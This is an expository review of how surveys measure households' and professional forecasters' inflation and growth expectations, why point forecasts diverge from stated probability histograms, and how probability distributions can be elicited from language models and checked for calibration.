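Since 2013 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked a national sample of households about inflation every month. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (Manski, 2017) reproduces the wording. Respondents give a "best guess" of the inflation rate over the next 12 months and assign probabilities to ten ranges, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. The survey randomizes which question comes first. Respondents see a running total of their probabilities and are asked to correct them if they don't add up to 100%.

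The ranges are two to four points wide, so the bounds are looser than in the Philadelphia survey, but a substantial minority of answers still fall outside them. Zhao (2023), in *Internal consistency of household inflation expectations*, found that most households gave a number close to the center of their histogram, and that consistency was higher among people with more income, education and financial literacy. Zhao's follow-up, *Uncertainty of Household Inflation Expectations* (2023), put the inconsistent share at about 20%, even counting a number as consistent if it fell within the bounds on any one of the mean, median or mode. In over half of the inconsistent pairs, or more than a tenth of all pairs, the number was more than four percentage points outside the bounds, a far larger gap than the average among professionals.

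Practice seems to make people's point predictions more consistent with their distributions. Households stay in the New York survey for up to 12 months, and Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch (2024), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, compared their answers from month to month. People who stay for the full year tend to be older, better educated and more numerate than those who drop out, so comparing all new and experienced respondents would mix practice with selection. They therefore focused on 5,969 people who completed all 12 surveys, giving 71,628 responses between June 2013 and December 2022. The share of these people whose point prediction was consistent with the mean of their histogram rose with experience.

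Over the same 12 months, respondents' average prediction also fell by about two percentage points, more than the average histogram mean did, and they came to use fewer ranges. Mitchell and colleagues interpret the rise in consistency as a sign that people learn to make more coherent forecasts. Some of the rise may reflect less extreme answers, which are more likely to fall inside the bounds whether or not the respondent has compared the prediction with the histogram.

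Accuracy also improved, most of all among people whose two answers had been inconsistent. Zhao likewise found that the people most likely to give consistent answers gave more accurate ones. But averaging only the consistent forecasts was no more accurate than averaging all of them.

### Should surveys ask for a single number?

Engelberg, Manski and Williams recommended that surveys ask only for probabilities, from which anyone who needs a single number can calculate one. Manski repeated the recommendation in 2017.

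They also argue that forecasters summarize their beliefs in different ways, which affects comparisons over time as well as between people. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the median prediction of its panel, whose members change gradually. If a forecaster who reports favorable numbers replaces one who reports the mean, the published median can change even if beliefs about the economy don't.

Engelberg and colleagues give an example from finance. Stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings tend to be too high when made long before the announcement, and the bias disappears as the announcement approaches. Some researchers think companies steer analysts toward figures that the companies can beat. Analysts might instead have accurate distributions and report a high percentile, whose value would move toward the median as their uncertainty shrank. We can't tell from the point forecasts alone which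 explanation is right.

A point prediction also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Economists have often tried to infer that uncertainty from the spread of predictions across a panel. Manski calls this practice illogical, because forecasters who all predict 2% may each be very unsure.

Clements thinks surveys should keep asking for point predictions, mainly because they are often the better forecasts. The 2025 paper compared both each point prediction and the mean of the same person's histogram with the actual outcome. For current-year inflation forecasts made in the first quarter, the median squared error was 0.102 for the point predictions and 0.155 for the histogram means. For those made in the fourth quarter, it was 0.004 and 0.042, respectively. The point predictions were more accurate at every horizon for inflation and at all but one for growth, although some of the differences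 were small.

The fourth-quarter comparison is somewhat unfair to the histograms, because a histogram's ranges are less precise than a single number. A forecaster who is sure that inflation will be 2.1% can only put 100% on the range from 2% to 3%, and a researcher will then estimate the mean at 2.5%. This can't explain point predictions that fall outside the bounds, and in those cases the evidence also favors the point predictions. Clements found that histograms from inconsistent pairs were generally less accurate than histograms from consistent pairs in the same survey, but the point predictions from inconsistent pairs were not much less accurate than the others.

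The 2012 paper had already raised doubts about the histograms. Clements tested whether each forecaster's probabilities matched the outcomes, for forecasters who had answered at least ten surveys in the same quarter of the year. About half of them failed at least one of two tests. Many gave too much probability to high inflation, and in first-quarter surveys many gave too much to low growth. Clements also found that forecasters revised their point predictions sensibly as the year went on, giving more weight to recent data, but the means of their histograms showed no such clear pattern.

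Engelberg and colleagues measured the favorable lean of point predictions against each forecaster's own histogram, and those histograms were too pessimistic. A point prediction can be more optimistic than the forecaster's histogram and also closer to what happened, so the mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

Household histograms also have problems. Mitchell and colleagues report that about a quarter of the households that used three or more ranges gave a histogram with more than one peak. Comerford, in *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations*, ran coherence tests on the New York survey and found that the histograms had reporting bias and selective nonresponse. A simple verbal question in the same survey had neither problem.

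Those who favor asking forecasters for probabilities and those who favor asking for point forecasts want different things from a survey. Measuring uncertainty requires probabilities, and Clements doesn't propose dropping them. If the aim is the most accurate single forecast, the evidence supports asking for one directly. Checking whether the point forecasts and probabilities agree also requires asking for both.

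Zhao proposes adjusting each household's histogram as little as possible until its mean or median equals the household's point prediction. Compared with the adjusted histograms, the originals understated overall uncertainty about inflation over the next year by about 9%. Zhao acknowledges that the adjusted figures cannot be proven more accurate, because nobody can observe how uncertain the households really were.

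## Why forecasters' point predictions are tilted

Professional forecasters tend to predict higher growth and lower inflation than their own probabilities imply, and economists have proposed several explanations. Errors in one direction may hurt forecasters more than errors in the other, or forecasters may choose a number with an audience in mind. The point prediction may also be sound, and the histogram of probabilities a poor record of what they think. These explanations imply different patterns, and none fits all the data.

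### Asymmetric loss

A forecaster who loses more by predicting growth too high than too low should choose a number below the mean of the distribution. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) asked how lopsided the losses of the Philadelphia Fed's panelists would have to be to explain their errors.

They assumed that the loss is the squared error multiplied by a weight: α if the forecast was too low, and 1 − α if it was too high. With α at 0.5, this is ordinary squared error. A forecaster who minimizes this loss will, over many forecasts, make errors that satisfy

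α × (total error from low forecasts) = (1 − α) × (total error from high forecasts).

α is therefore the share of the total error that comes from forecasts that were too high. Suppose a forecaster's errors over ten years add up to 100 percentage points, 60 from low forecasts and 40 from high ones. Then α is 0.4, and the forecaster must weight an over-prediction 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as heavily as an under-prediction of the same size.

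Any record of errors produces some value of α, so the estimate alone can't show that the forecaster is rational. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated α after weighting the errors by information the forecaster had at the time, such as the previous error. A rational forecaster with a fixed loss function should give roughly the same α each time. If the values differ too much, asymmetric loss of this kind doesn't explain the errors.

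The 108 panelists had each made at least 20 quarterly forecasts of nominal output growth, which includes inflation. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average. Tests that assumed symmetric loss rejected rationality for 19 to 56 of the 108, depending on the information used. Tests that allowed asymmetric loss mostly had rejection rates close to the 5% expected by chance. Most values of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the required asymmetry was modest.

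This is weaker support for asymmetric loss than it seems because, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge, the tests have little power to detect irrationality in such short records. Grolmusz (2023), working with Lieli and Stinchcombe, also describes a serious identification problem in Elliott and colleagues' method for estimating α.

The direction of the tilt is a bigger difficulty. An α below 0.5 means that over-predicting growth is a worse error than under-predicting it, so panelists should report numbers below their own means. But Engelberg, Manski and Williams found that when growth predictions fell outside the bounds on the mean, most were above them.

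Both findings can be true if the panelists' beliefs are too pessimistic. Suppose growth averages 5%, a forecaster predicts 4.5%, and the mean of the forecaster's histogram is 4.2%. The prediction is 0.5 points below average growth but 0.3 points above the histogram's mean. Elliott and colleagues' method attributes the shortfall to a fear of over-predicting, because it assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are right on average. Someone who treated the histogram as an accurate record of those beliefs would instead infer a fear of under-predicting.

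The average error also depends on the sample. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) used data from the same survey but measured growth differently. The panel's predictions of nominal growth were 0.26 points too high on average, though this error was not statistically significant. An estimate of which error is worse for forecasters can therefore change with the period or the forecast horizon.

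The evidence for asymmetric loss would be stronger if forecasters with different jobs had different tilts. The Livingston survey, another long-running American survey of economists, records where its participants work. Elliott and colleagues found values of α closer to 0.5 for academics than for forecasters in industry or banking. They rejected rationality with symmetric loss for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry forecasters and 6 of the 15 bankers. We would expect this pattern if employers' costs mattered, but the groups are very small.

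### Tilts that depend on the forecast

How much an error matters may also depend on the state of the economy. Patton and Timmermann proposed a flexible way to estimate a forecaster's loss function, and in 2007 they applied it to the growth forecasts in the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers. Their method let the function's shape vary with the growth rate.

Schmidt and colleagues also studied the Greenbook, but they estimated which percentile the staff were reporting rather than a loss function, since many loss functions can produce the same forecasts. They used predictions of the next quarter's growth from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made near the end of a quarter were compatible with a constant percentile, the 59th. For forecasts made around the middle of a quarter, the estimated percentile rose with the predicted growth rate, from about the 46th for zero growth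 to the 59th for 3% and the 67th for 5%. The staff thus seem to have overstated growth when they expected a boom. The evidence on recessions was inconclusive.

Weather forecasts show a similar tilt. Schmidt and colleagues treated 2,192 daily rainfall forecasts for London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts as expectiles. The expectile at level 0.5 is the mean. The estimated level was about 0.42 for a forecast of 1 millimeter and 0.70 for a forecast of 10 millimeters, so the forecasts exaggerated heavy rain.

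A computer model produces the rainfall forecasts, so concerns about clients or careers don't directly influence them. The experts who tune the model might prefer too many warnings to too few, but a model that responds too strongly to its data would also exaggerate heavy rain. A tilt that looks like caution, or like optimism in growth forecasts, can therefore come from ordinary forecasting error.

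### Reporting the most likely outcome

Some forecasters may report the mode, which can look like a tilt to anyone who expects the mean. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an experiment by Kröger and Pierrot in which participants summarizing a distribution as a single number most often chose the mode. Their own analysis of income forecasts also favored the mode, but not for everyone. Answers from younger people with below-median incomes fit no measure of the center, while those from people with high incomes fit many.

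For the Greenbook forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues rejected the median and the mode but not the mean. They point out that the staff use econometric models, which are generally built to predict the mean. Reporting the mean is compatible with the 59th percentile that Schmidt and colleagues found for the late forecasts, because the mean lies above the median when a distribution has a longer upper tail.

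When Clements compared the Philadelphia panel's growth predictions with the mode, their favorable tilt mostly disappeared, so reporting the mode could explain it. The tilt in the inflation predictions remained and needs another explanation.

### Forecasting for an audience

Forecasters may also benefit from being noticed. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) showed that economists with identical beliefs may publish different predictions. In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from making the year's best forecast. Forecasters who tie for first place share the publicity.

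Suppose 100 forecasters all think there is a 25% chance of 1% growth, a 50% chance of 2% and a 25% chance of 3%, and that they care only about publicity, a prize split equally among those who predict correctly. If everyone predicts 2%, each has a 50% chance of a hundredth of the prize, worth 0.5% of the prize on average. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of the whole prize. Forecasters will keep switching until 25 predict 1%, 50 predict 2% and 25 predict 3%, when every prediction is worth 1% of the prize on average. The spread of predictions then matches the probabilities they all share. If forecasters are also paid for accuracy, more of them move back toward 2%.

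Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 predictions of the next year's growth from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, published between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly advised their own managers, differed by an average of 0.37 points.

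The publicity model explains why predictions scatter, but not why they lean toward good news. In the model, when too many forecasters choose high numbers, low numbers become more attractive, so the average stays close to the true mean. In the newsletter data, a forecaster's industry explained 10% of the variation in how far predictions were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it.

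*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two motives, reputation and winning a contest, that push forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose public information suggests 2% growth and a forecaster's private research suggests 4%. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%.

A forecaster who cares about reputation wants their private research to look good to clients. Clients who assume that forecasts are honest can infer from a forecast of 3% that the research pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 3%, and would look better informed if clients thought the research had pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster whose research pointed to 3% would predict 2.5%, so this forecaster predicts 2.5% too. Concern for reputation pulls the forecast toward what everyone already believed.

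This only works while clients don't understand the forecasters' incentive. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once clients do, forecasts no longer lean toward the public view but become less precise, because forecasters can't credibly reveal everything they know.

In a contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster, the same person would predict more than 3%. Few rivals will be close to the outcome if growth is far from 2%, so a correct prediction is more valuable the farther it is from 2%. Contestants therefore give their private research too much weight.

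The two motives produce different forecast errors. In a contest, high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low, while shading toward the public view does the reverse. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of forecast errors that support the contest model. But either motive can push a forecast up or down, depending on whether the forecaster's private research is more or less optimistic than the public information. So neither motive would make a whole panel lean toward favorable outcomes year after year.

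A forecaster who wants to influence listeners could tilt their predictions. A bank that sells shares, for example, might prefer its clients to expect growth. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes this kind of bias in its model, alongside reputation and competition. Laster and colleagues cite Ito's finding that exchange rate forecasts leaned toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. They found little sign of this in growth forecasts, but their data didn't separate firms that gain more from growth from those that gain less, so it would have been hard to detect.

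### The objection from anonymity

Engelberg, Manski and Williams object that the Philadelphia survey is anonymous. The Fed doesn't reveal who made which prediction, so a panelist can't win publicity or clients with a bold number.

One reply is that panelists don't make new predictions for the survey. Elliott and colleagues think panelists probably submit the numbers they already use or give to clients. Gemmi and Valchev offer direct evidence that panelists, for convenience, give the Philadelphia Fed the same forecasts they give to surveys that print their names. Any incentives in the public surveys would then carry over to the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous one. If panelists fill in the histogram only for the Philadelphia Fed, those incentives might affect their point predictions but not their probabilities, which would produce the kind of mismatch Engelberg and colleagues found.

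Gemmi and Valchev also found that, in their predictions, panelists gave too little weight to the previous survey's average prediction, which they could all see, and too much to the rest of their information. Forecasters would do this if they were strategically trying to stand out. The pattern was absent from the Greenbook, which the Fed keeps private for five years. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' beliefs differ 20% to 80% less than their predictions do.

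Overconfidence could produce much the same pattern, because forecasters who trust their own research too much will also neglect the consensus. Laster and colleagues attribute this explanation to Ehrbeck and Waldmann. Comparing forecasters' point predictions with their histograms could help distinguish overconfidence from strategy. An overconfident forecaster believes the exaggerated number, so the histogram should be centered on it, whereas a strategic forecaster who reports an honest histogram should center it closer to the consensus.

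Forecasters can be optimistic about growth without a strategic motive. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* examines forecasters affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, who have strong incentives to be accurate. They too lowered their growth forecasts step by step, a pattern researchers often associate with stock analysts who want to please company managers.

### Problems with the histogram

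All the explanations so far assume that the histogram shows what the forecaster believes. If it doesn't, that may be why the point prediction and the histogram don't match.

*Delayed updating.* A panelist might revise the point prediction every quarter but copy the histogram from the last survey. After news that inflation is falling, the point prediction would drop from 2.5% to 2.0% while the histogram's mean stayed at 2.5%. The prediction would look too optimistic only because the histogram was out of date.

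This explanation implies that point predictions tilt in the direction of recent news. In Gemmi and Valchev's data, the panel's average prediction fell between surveys by 0.08 points for inflation and 0.16 points for real growth. Point predictions for both would therefore tend to be too low relative to histograms that forecasters hadn't updated. Inflation predictions did tilt low, but growth predictions tilted high.

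Clements's results also give mixed support for delayed updating. Histogram means changed with no clear pattern during the year, as one would expect if many histograms were out of date. But his gap of about 0.15 points for inflation comes from forecasters who hadn't changed their prediction since the previous quarter, and a histogram from that quarter should still match that prediction. Delayed updating could explain this gap only if some histograms were more than a quarter out of date.

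People often round probabilities to multiples of five or ten percent, which distorts small chances most. Suppose a forecaster sees a 2% chance of a recession in which growth would be five points lower than otherwise. Rounding that chance down to zero raises the mean of the histogram by 0.1 points, so an honest prediction of the mean looks too pessimistic. Rounding it up to 5% lowers the mean by 0.15 points and makes the same prediction look too optimistic. Rounding could therefore explain the favorable lean only if forecasters usually round small chances of bad outcomes up.

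Respondents who are unsure may put some probability in bins near the middle of whatever scale the survey offers. From 1992 to 2013, the Philadelphia survey's inflation scale ran from below 0% to 8% or more, so its middle was 4%, while inflation was usually around 2%. A forecaster who expected 2% but spread a tenth of the probability evenly around 4% would have a histogram mean of 2.2%, so a prediction of 2% would look 0.2 points too low. That is slightly more than the average gap Clements found.

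The growth scale could have had the same effect. For most of those years it ran from below −2% to 6% or more, centered on 2%, while growth in the 1990s was often 3% or 4%. A pull toward the middle would have made the histograms too pessimistic, with growth too low and inflation too high.

In 2014 the Philadelphia Fed switched to half-point intervals for inflation, which moved the middle of the scale to 2%. In Clements's data for 2014 to 2019, early predictions of the next year's inflation no longer leaned toward low numbers. The timing fits the bin explanation but doesn't prove it, because the outlook for inflation had also changed.

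The New York Fed's scale for households is centered on zero. Someone who puts 10% in each of its ten ranges has a histogram mean of zero, even if their best guess is 5%. A pull toward the middle of the scale would therefore make households' predictions of inflation look too high compared with their histogram means, not too low.

Mismatches may occur because filling in a histogram is harder than giving a number. If so, they should be more common among people with weaker numerical skills and become rarer with practice, as they do in the New York survey. But there is no obvious reason why such mistakes would favor good news, so difficulty can help explain how often mismatches occur, but not their direction.

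Comerford found evidence of reporting bias in the households' histograms, and Clements found evidence that many professionals' histograms were too pessimistic. These findings are reasons to doubt the histograms more than the simpler answers. At least part of the professionals' apparent optimism therefore comes from excessive pessimism in their histograms.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation implies about the gap between a forecaster's point prediction and histogram. For the motives, it shows what follows if the forecaster reports the histogram honestly.

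| Explanation | Direction of the gap | Over several years | As uncertainty grows | If the forecaster has no audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric loss | Away from the costlier error | Stable while the costs are stable | Widens | Remains if the costs are the forecaster's own |
| Reputation with naive clients | Toward the public view | Changes with the forecaster's private information | Narrows if the public view becomes vaguer | Disappears |
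| Publicity or a contest | Away from the consensus | Changes with the forecaster's position | Tends to widen | Disappears |
| Influencing listeners | Toward what suits the employer | Stable while the job is the same | Unclear | Disappears |
| Reporting the mode | Away from the longer tail | Stable while the skew is stable | Widens if the skew grows too | Remains |
| Delayed updating | With the latest news | Changes with the news | Widens if revisions get larger | Remains |
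| Pull toward the middle of the scale | Prediction on the far side of the histogram's mean from the middle | Stable until the scale or outlook changes | Widens | Remains |
| Rounding or difficulty | Either way | Fades with practice | Tends to widen | Remains |

Forecasters' point predictions tilt toward good news, meaning higher growth and lower inflation. This counts against publicity, contests and simple mistakes as the main cause, because none of them favors good news. The bin explanation can account for the tilt in both growth and inflation. Asymmetric loss can too, but only if over-predicting inflation and under-predicting growth are the worse errors for forecasters, and Elliott and colleagues inferred the reverse for growth.

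Steady incentives from a forecaster's job can't account for most of the variation in percentiles. A panelist whose employer always benefits from optimism should report a similar percentile every year, but in the Philadelphia data, the correlation between a forecaster's percentiles a year apart was below 0.1.

*Uncertainty* is of limited help in telling the explanations apart. The gap between a panelist's point prediction and their histogram tends to be larger when the histogram is wider, as asymmetric loss implies, but several other explanations imply the same. Reputation is the exception. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, participants reported to evaluators who judged how well informed they were, and they were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

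The most direct test of strategic reporting would be to change the audience, but comparing existing surveys can't isolate its effect if forecasters reuse their public numbers. A survey could instead ask for new predictions and randomly tell half of its panel that it will publish their names. If this changed the predictions but not the histograms, strategy would be the likely cause. The survey could also randomly give panelists scales with different midpoints. If the histograms moved with the midpoint while the predictions stayed the same, at least part of the mismatch would come from the questionnaire.

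## Obtaining a distribution from a language model

A researcher can learn a human forecaster's distribution only by asking for it. A language model allows other methods too, because it produces text from probabilities that the researcher can sometimes read. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities the model gives to possible next pieces of text | One response, plus output data that some companies withhold |
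| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times and counts the answers | Tens or hundreds of responses |
| Written list | Asks for every possible answer with its probability | One longer response |
| Written range or quantiles | Asks, for example, for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value | One response |
| Probe | Trains a small network to predict the model's answers from its internal activations | Access to the model's internals, and many sampled answers for training |

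These methods can give very different distributions for the same question, so anyone checking coherence has to choose among them.

### Token probabilities

Models write text in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every possible token. If a model must answer a multiple-choice question with only a letter, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to total 100%.

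It is harder to obtain a distribution over longer answers, because the model gives each wording its own probability and nobody can list every wording. "Paris" and "The answer is Paris", for example, have separate probabilities but mean the same thing. Token probabilities can also mislead when the model reasons before answering. Once it has written "so the answer must be B", the token B will have a probability close to 100%, even if the model would have reasoned its way to C on another attempt. Epstein and colleagues call this tunnel vision.

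*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence. The researchers asked four models, all now outdated, factual questions from Google searches and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also classified each answer as certain or uncertain by whether the average log probability of its tokens was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

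GPT-3.5 Turbo called 79% of its answers certain, but only 42% were correct. Its stated certainty matched the correctness of the answer 53% of the time, compared with 67% for its token probabilities. For Llama 2, the figures were 45% and 73%. That 73% is only slightly better than labeling every answer "uncertain", which would have been right 70% of the time because Llama 2 got 70% of the questions wrong.

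Ni and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probability were only weakly related across individual questions, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38. Part of the reason is that a choice between two words can't express small differences in confidence. When the researchers averaged over groups of questions with similar token probabilities, the correlation was at least 0.75 in six of eight comparisons, so stated confidence did tend to rise with token probability.

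### Repeated sampling

A researcher can instead ask the same question in many separate conversations and count how often each answer appears. This requires only the model's text output. It also captures differences in reasoning, because the model works through the question again each time.

Estimating a distribution by sampling is imprecise unless there are many responses. If a model gives some answer half the time, its share of 50 responses will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. If the model gives an answer 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 50 responses. Learning about unlikely outcomes this way therefore takes many responses. When the answers are sentences, researchers also have to decide which ones mean the same thing, and they usually use another model to do this.

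The sampled distribution also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable tokens. At temperature 1, the model uses the probabilities it computed. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the model will give them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it will always give the first answer.

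Even at temperature 1, many models hardly vary their answers. Kirchhof and colleagues found that, for 71% of their factual questions, Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time. A model can repeat a false answer consistently, so this doesn't show that the answers were right.

### Written lists of probabilities

The most direct method is to ask the model to write down a distribution. Wang and colleagues told models to list all possible answers with probabilities that sum to 1. For questions without a fixed list of options, the models could assign some probability to "None of the above".

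They compared this with asking for a single answer and its confidence, and with asking for two guesses, each with a confidence. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions about general knowledge and medical diagnosis.

| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
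| Qwen3-4B | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

The distributions were much better calibrated, but part of the improvement may come simply from requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. If a model's confidence in its answers adds up to 150%, making it add up to 100% will lower most of the numbers, which improves calibration if the model is overconfident. When Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement, GPT-4.1's calibration gap on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When they then rescaled the model's numbers themselves, the gap fell to 0.109, below the original 0.136.

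On open-ended questions, rescaling made GPT-4.1's confidence worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, so having the model fit the probabilities together itself seems to add some information. The "None of the above" option also mattered, especially for the small Qwen3-4B. Without that option, Qwen3-4B's gap on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501.

The method did worse on mathematics. On a set of olympiad problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution instead of a single answer and its confidence reduced the share of correct answers from 73% to 67% and widened the gap from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a calculation leads to a single result, which leaves the model with no plausible alternatives to list. Further training that rewarded both correct answers and accurate probabilities raised that share to 74% and cut the gap to 0.205.

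### Results from late 2026

Newer models also give different probabilities when the format changes. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) described everyday scenes to models and asked how likely it was that a statement about each scene was true. Jhang asked for either a single probability or five weighted estimates of it, which Jhang then averaged using the weights. The table shows how often the result was extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%).

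| Model | Single probability | Average of five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low reasoning effort | 38.8% | 22.5% |

Averaging alone would produce some of this difference, because an average can be extreme only if most of the estimates are extreme. The scenes also have no correct probabilities, so the results can't show which format is better calibrated.

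Asking for five estimates also made small models' probabilities respond less to new information. Jhang gave each model an extra fact that made the statement more or less likely, and measured how far the probability moved in the right direction. For OLMo-2-7B, the average movement fell from 20 percentage points with a single probability to 6 with five estimates. For gpt-6.1-sol, it fell only from 25 to 23. A format that works well for a leading model may therefore give misleading results for a small one.

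### Can a model describe its own sampled distribution?

If a model could accurately describe how its answers vary, we wouldn't need to sample them. Kirchhof and colleagues developed a measure called SelfReflect to test whether models can do this. It scores how well a written summary, such as "probably Paris, but possibly Toulouse or Marseille", matches the answers a model actually gives.

They draw 50 answers from the model. They then draw another answer, hide one of its words, and have a second model guess the word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the second model should give each possible word the same probability both times. The score is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities over many hidden words, so lower is better.

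The SelfReflect measure picks up small omissions. Kirchhof and colleagues compared complete summaries with accurate ones that left out some possibilities. SelfReflect gave the complete summary the better score 94% of the time, while a language model judge chose it only 48% of the time.

They then tested whether models could write good summaries of their own answers. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the larger models.

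| Model | Ordinary single answer | Summary of possible answers | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Each model's summary of its sampled answers, written without seeing them, represented them less accurately than a single answer to the question did. The same was true of four models trained for step-by-step reasoning. One cause was that models mentioned alternatives they would almost never give. On 36% of all questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer in every sample but offered several in the summary it wrote after reasoning. A single answer, by contrast, hid real variation on 46% of questions.

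The remedy was to sample 10 or 20 answers and give them back to the model to summarize. With 20 answers, the summaries scored better than ordinary answers for every model except the smallest, and about as well as summaries people wrote from the same kind of samples. The process took 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. The summaries included the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 71% for ordinary answers.

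This remedy suits a user who wants to see the alternatives, but it would undermine a coherence check, because a model that has just read its own sampled answers can copy their frequencies into its stated distribution. Agreement between the stated and sampled distributions would then show only that the model can summarize text.

### Ranges for numerical questions

When the answer is a number, researchers often ask the model for a range that has a given chance of containing the true value. The ends of the range are quantiles of the stated distribution. For example, a 90% range usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

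Epstein and colleagues tested such ranges with FermiEval, a set of estimation problems from a school science competition. One problem is to estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10<sup>13</sup>). The models gave the ends of each range as whole powers of ten. Their 99% ranges contained the answer to only about 65% of the 500 test questions. The commercial models tested were small, inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the figure may not apply to current leading models.

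Asking for more certainty barely helped. The table shows how often the answer fell within the ranges GPT-4o-mini wrote and within those the researchers built from its token probabilities.

| Requested chance | Written range | Range from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

If the model's distribution were calibrated, about 9% of the true answers would fall inside the 99% range but outside the 90% range. Only 1% did. The stated distribution itself is therefore wrong, not just the model's point answer or its confidence in that answer. About a third of the time, the true value is far from the center, among the values the distribution leaves out.

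A check that only compared the point answer with this distribution could miss the problem, because a point answer in the middle of a far too narrow range still looks coherent. Comparing ranges for different levels might reveal more. The 95% range should contain the 90% range, but the drop from 63% to 59% means that on at least about 20 questions, the correct answer was inside the 90% range but outside the 95% range. Some of this may be random variation between responses.

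Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that the share barely rises because a model has a reasonable distribution but uses only a random slice of it each time it answers, and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range will cover 0.90 × 65% ≈ 59%, and a 99% range will cover 0.99 × 65% ≈ 64%. These figures are close to the results for GPT-4o-mini, but other explanations could also fit those results.

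The hypothesis suggests a remedy, which is to ask for a 99% range many times, then take the 0.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 99.5th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis is right, the result approaches the correct range for the model's full distribution as the number of responses grows.

The ranges built from token probabilities contained the right answer at rates much closer to the requested levels. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer with only the power of ten, as a whole number, and read the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. They added numbers to the range, most likely first, until the probabilities added up to the requested level. On a score that penalizes both wide ranges and missed answers, these ranges did better than the written ones at 95% and 99% but worse at 90%. The researchers couldn't repeat this with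 other companies' models because those companies' services didn't provide enough token probabilities.

They also corrected the written ranges using 500 other questions with known answers, widening every range by an amount based on past misses. This brought coverage close to the requested levels for all the models. But the corrected ranges depend on the model's past misses as well as its reports, so they can't be used to test whether the reports themselves are consistent with each other.

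A histogram might work better than a range. Jhang cites a 2010 study by Haran and colleagues in which people were less overconfident when they assigned probabilities to intervals covering the whole range of possible values. Models might benefit too, because a histogram requires them to assign probabilities to values they would otherwise leave out.

### Reading the distribution from internal activations

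*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* describes a way to estimate a model's sampled distribution without sampling from the model each time. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue. For each sequence, they recorded the model's internal activations just before it wrote the next number, and sampled 100 continuations. They then trained probes on the activations to predict the median and other quantiles of the samples.

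Training a standard network would mostly reduce its errors on the largest numbers, because those errors are the biggest. The researchers therefore had each probe predict the order of magnitude and the digits separately. For a median of 4,200, the probe would predict thousands for the order of magnitude and 4.2 for the digits.

The probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's samples on artificial series like those in the probe's training data. That share was 82% for a probe trained on real data, such as airline passenger numbers, and tested on kinds of data it hadn't seen. It was 68% for a probe trained only on artificial series and tested on real data. A single reading from the probe predicted the next value in a series about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

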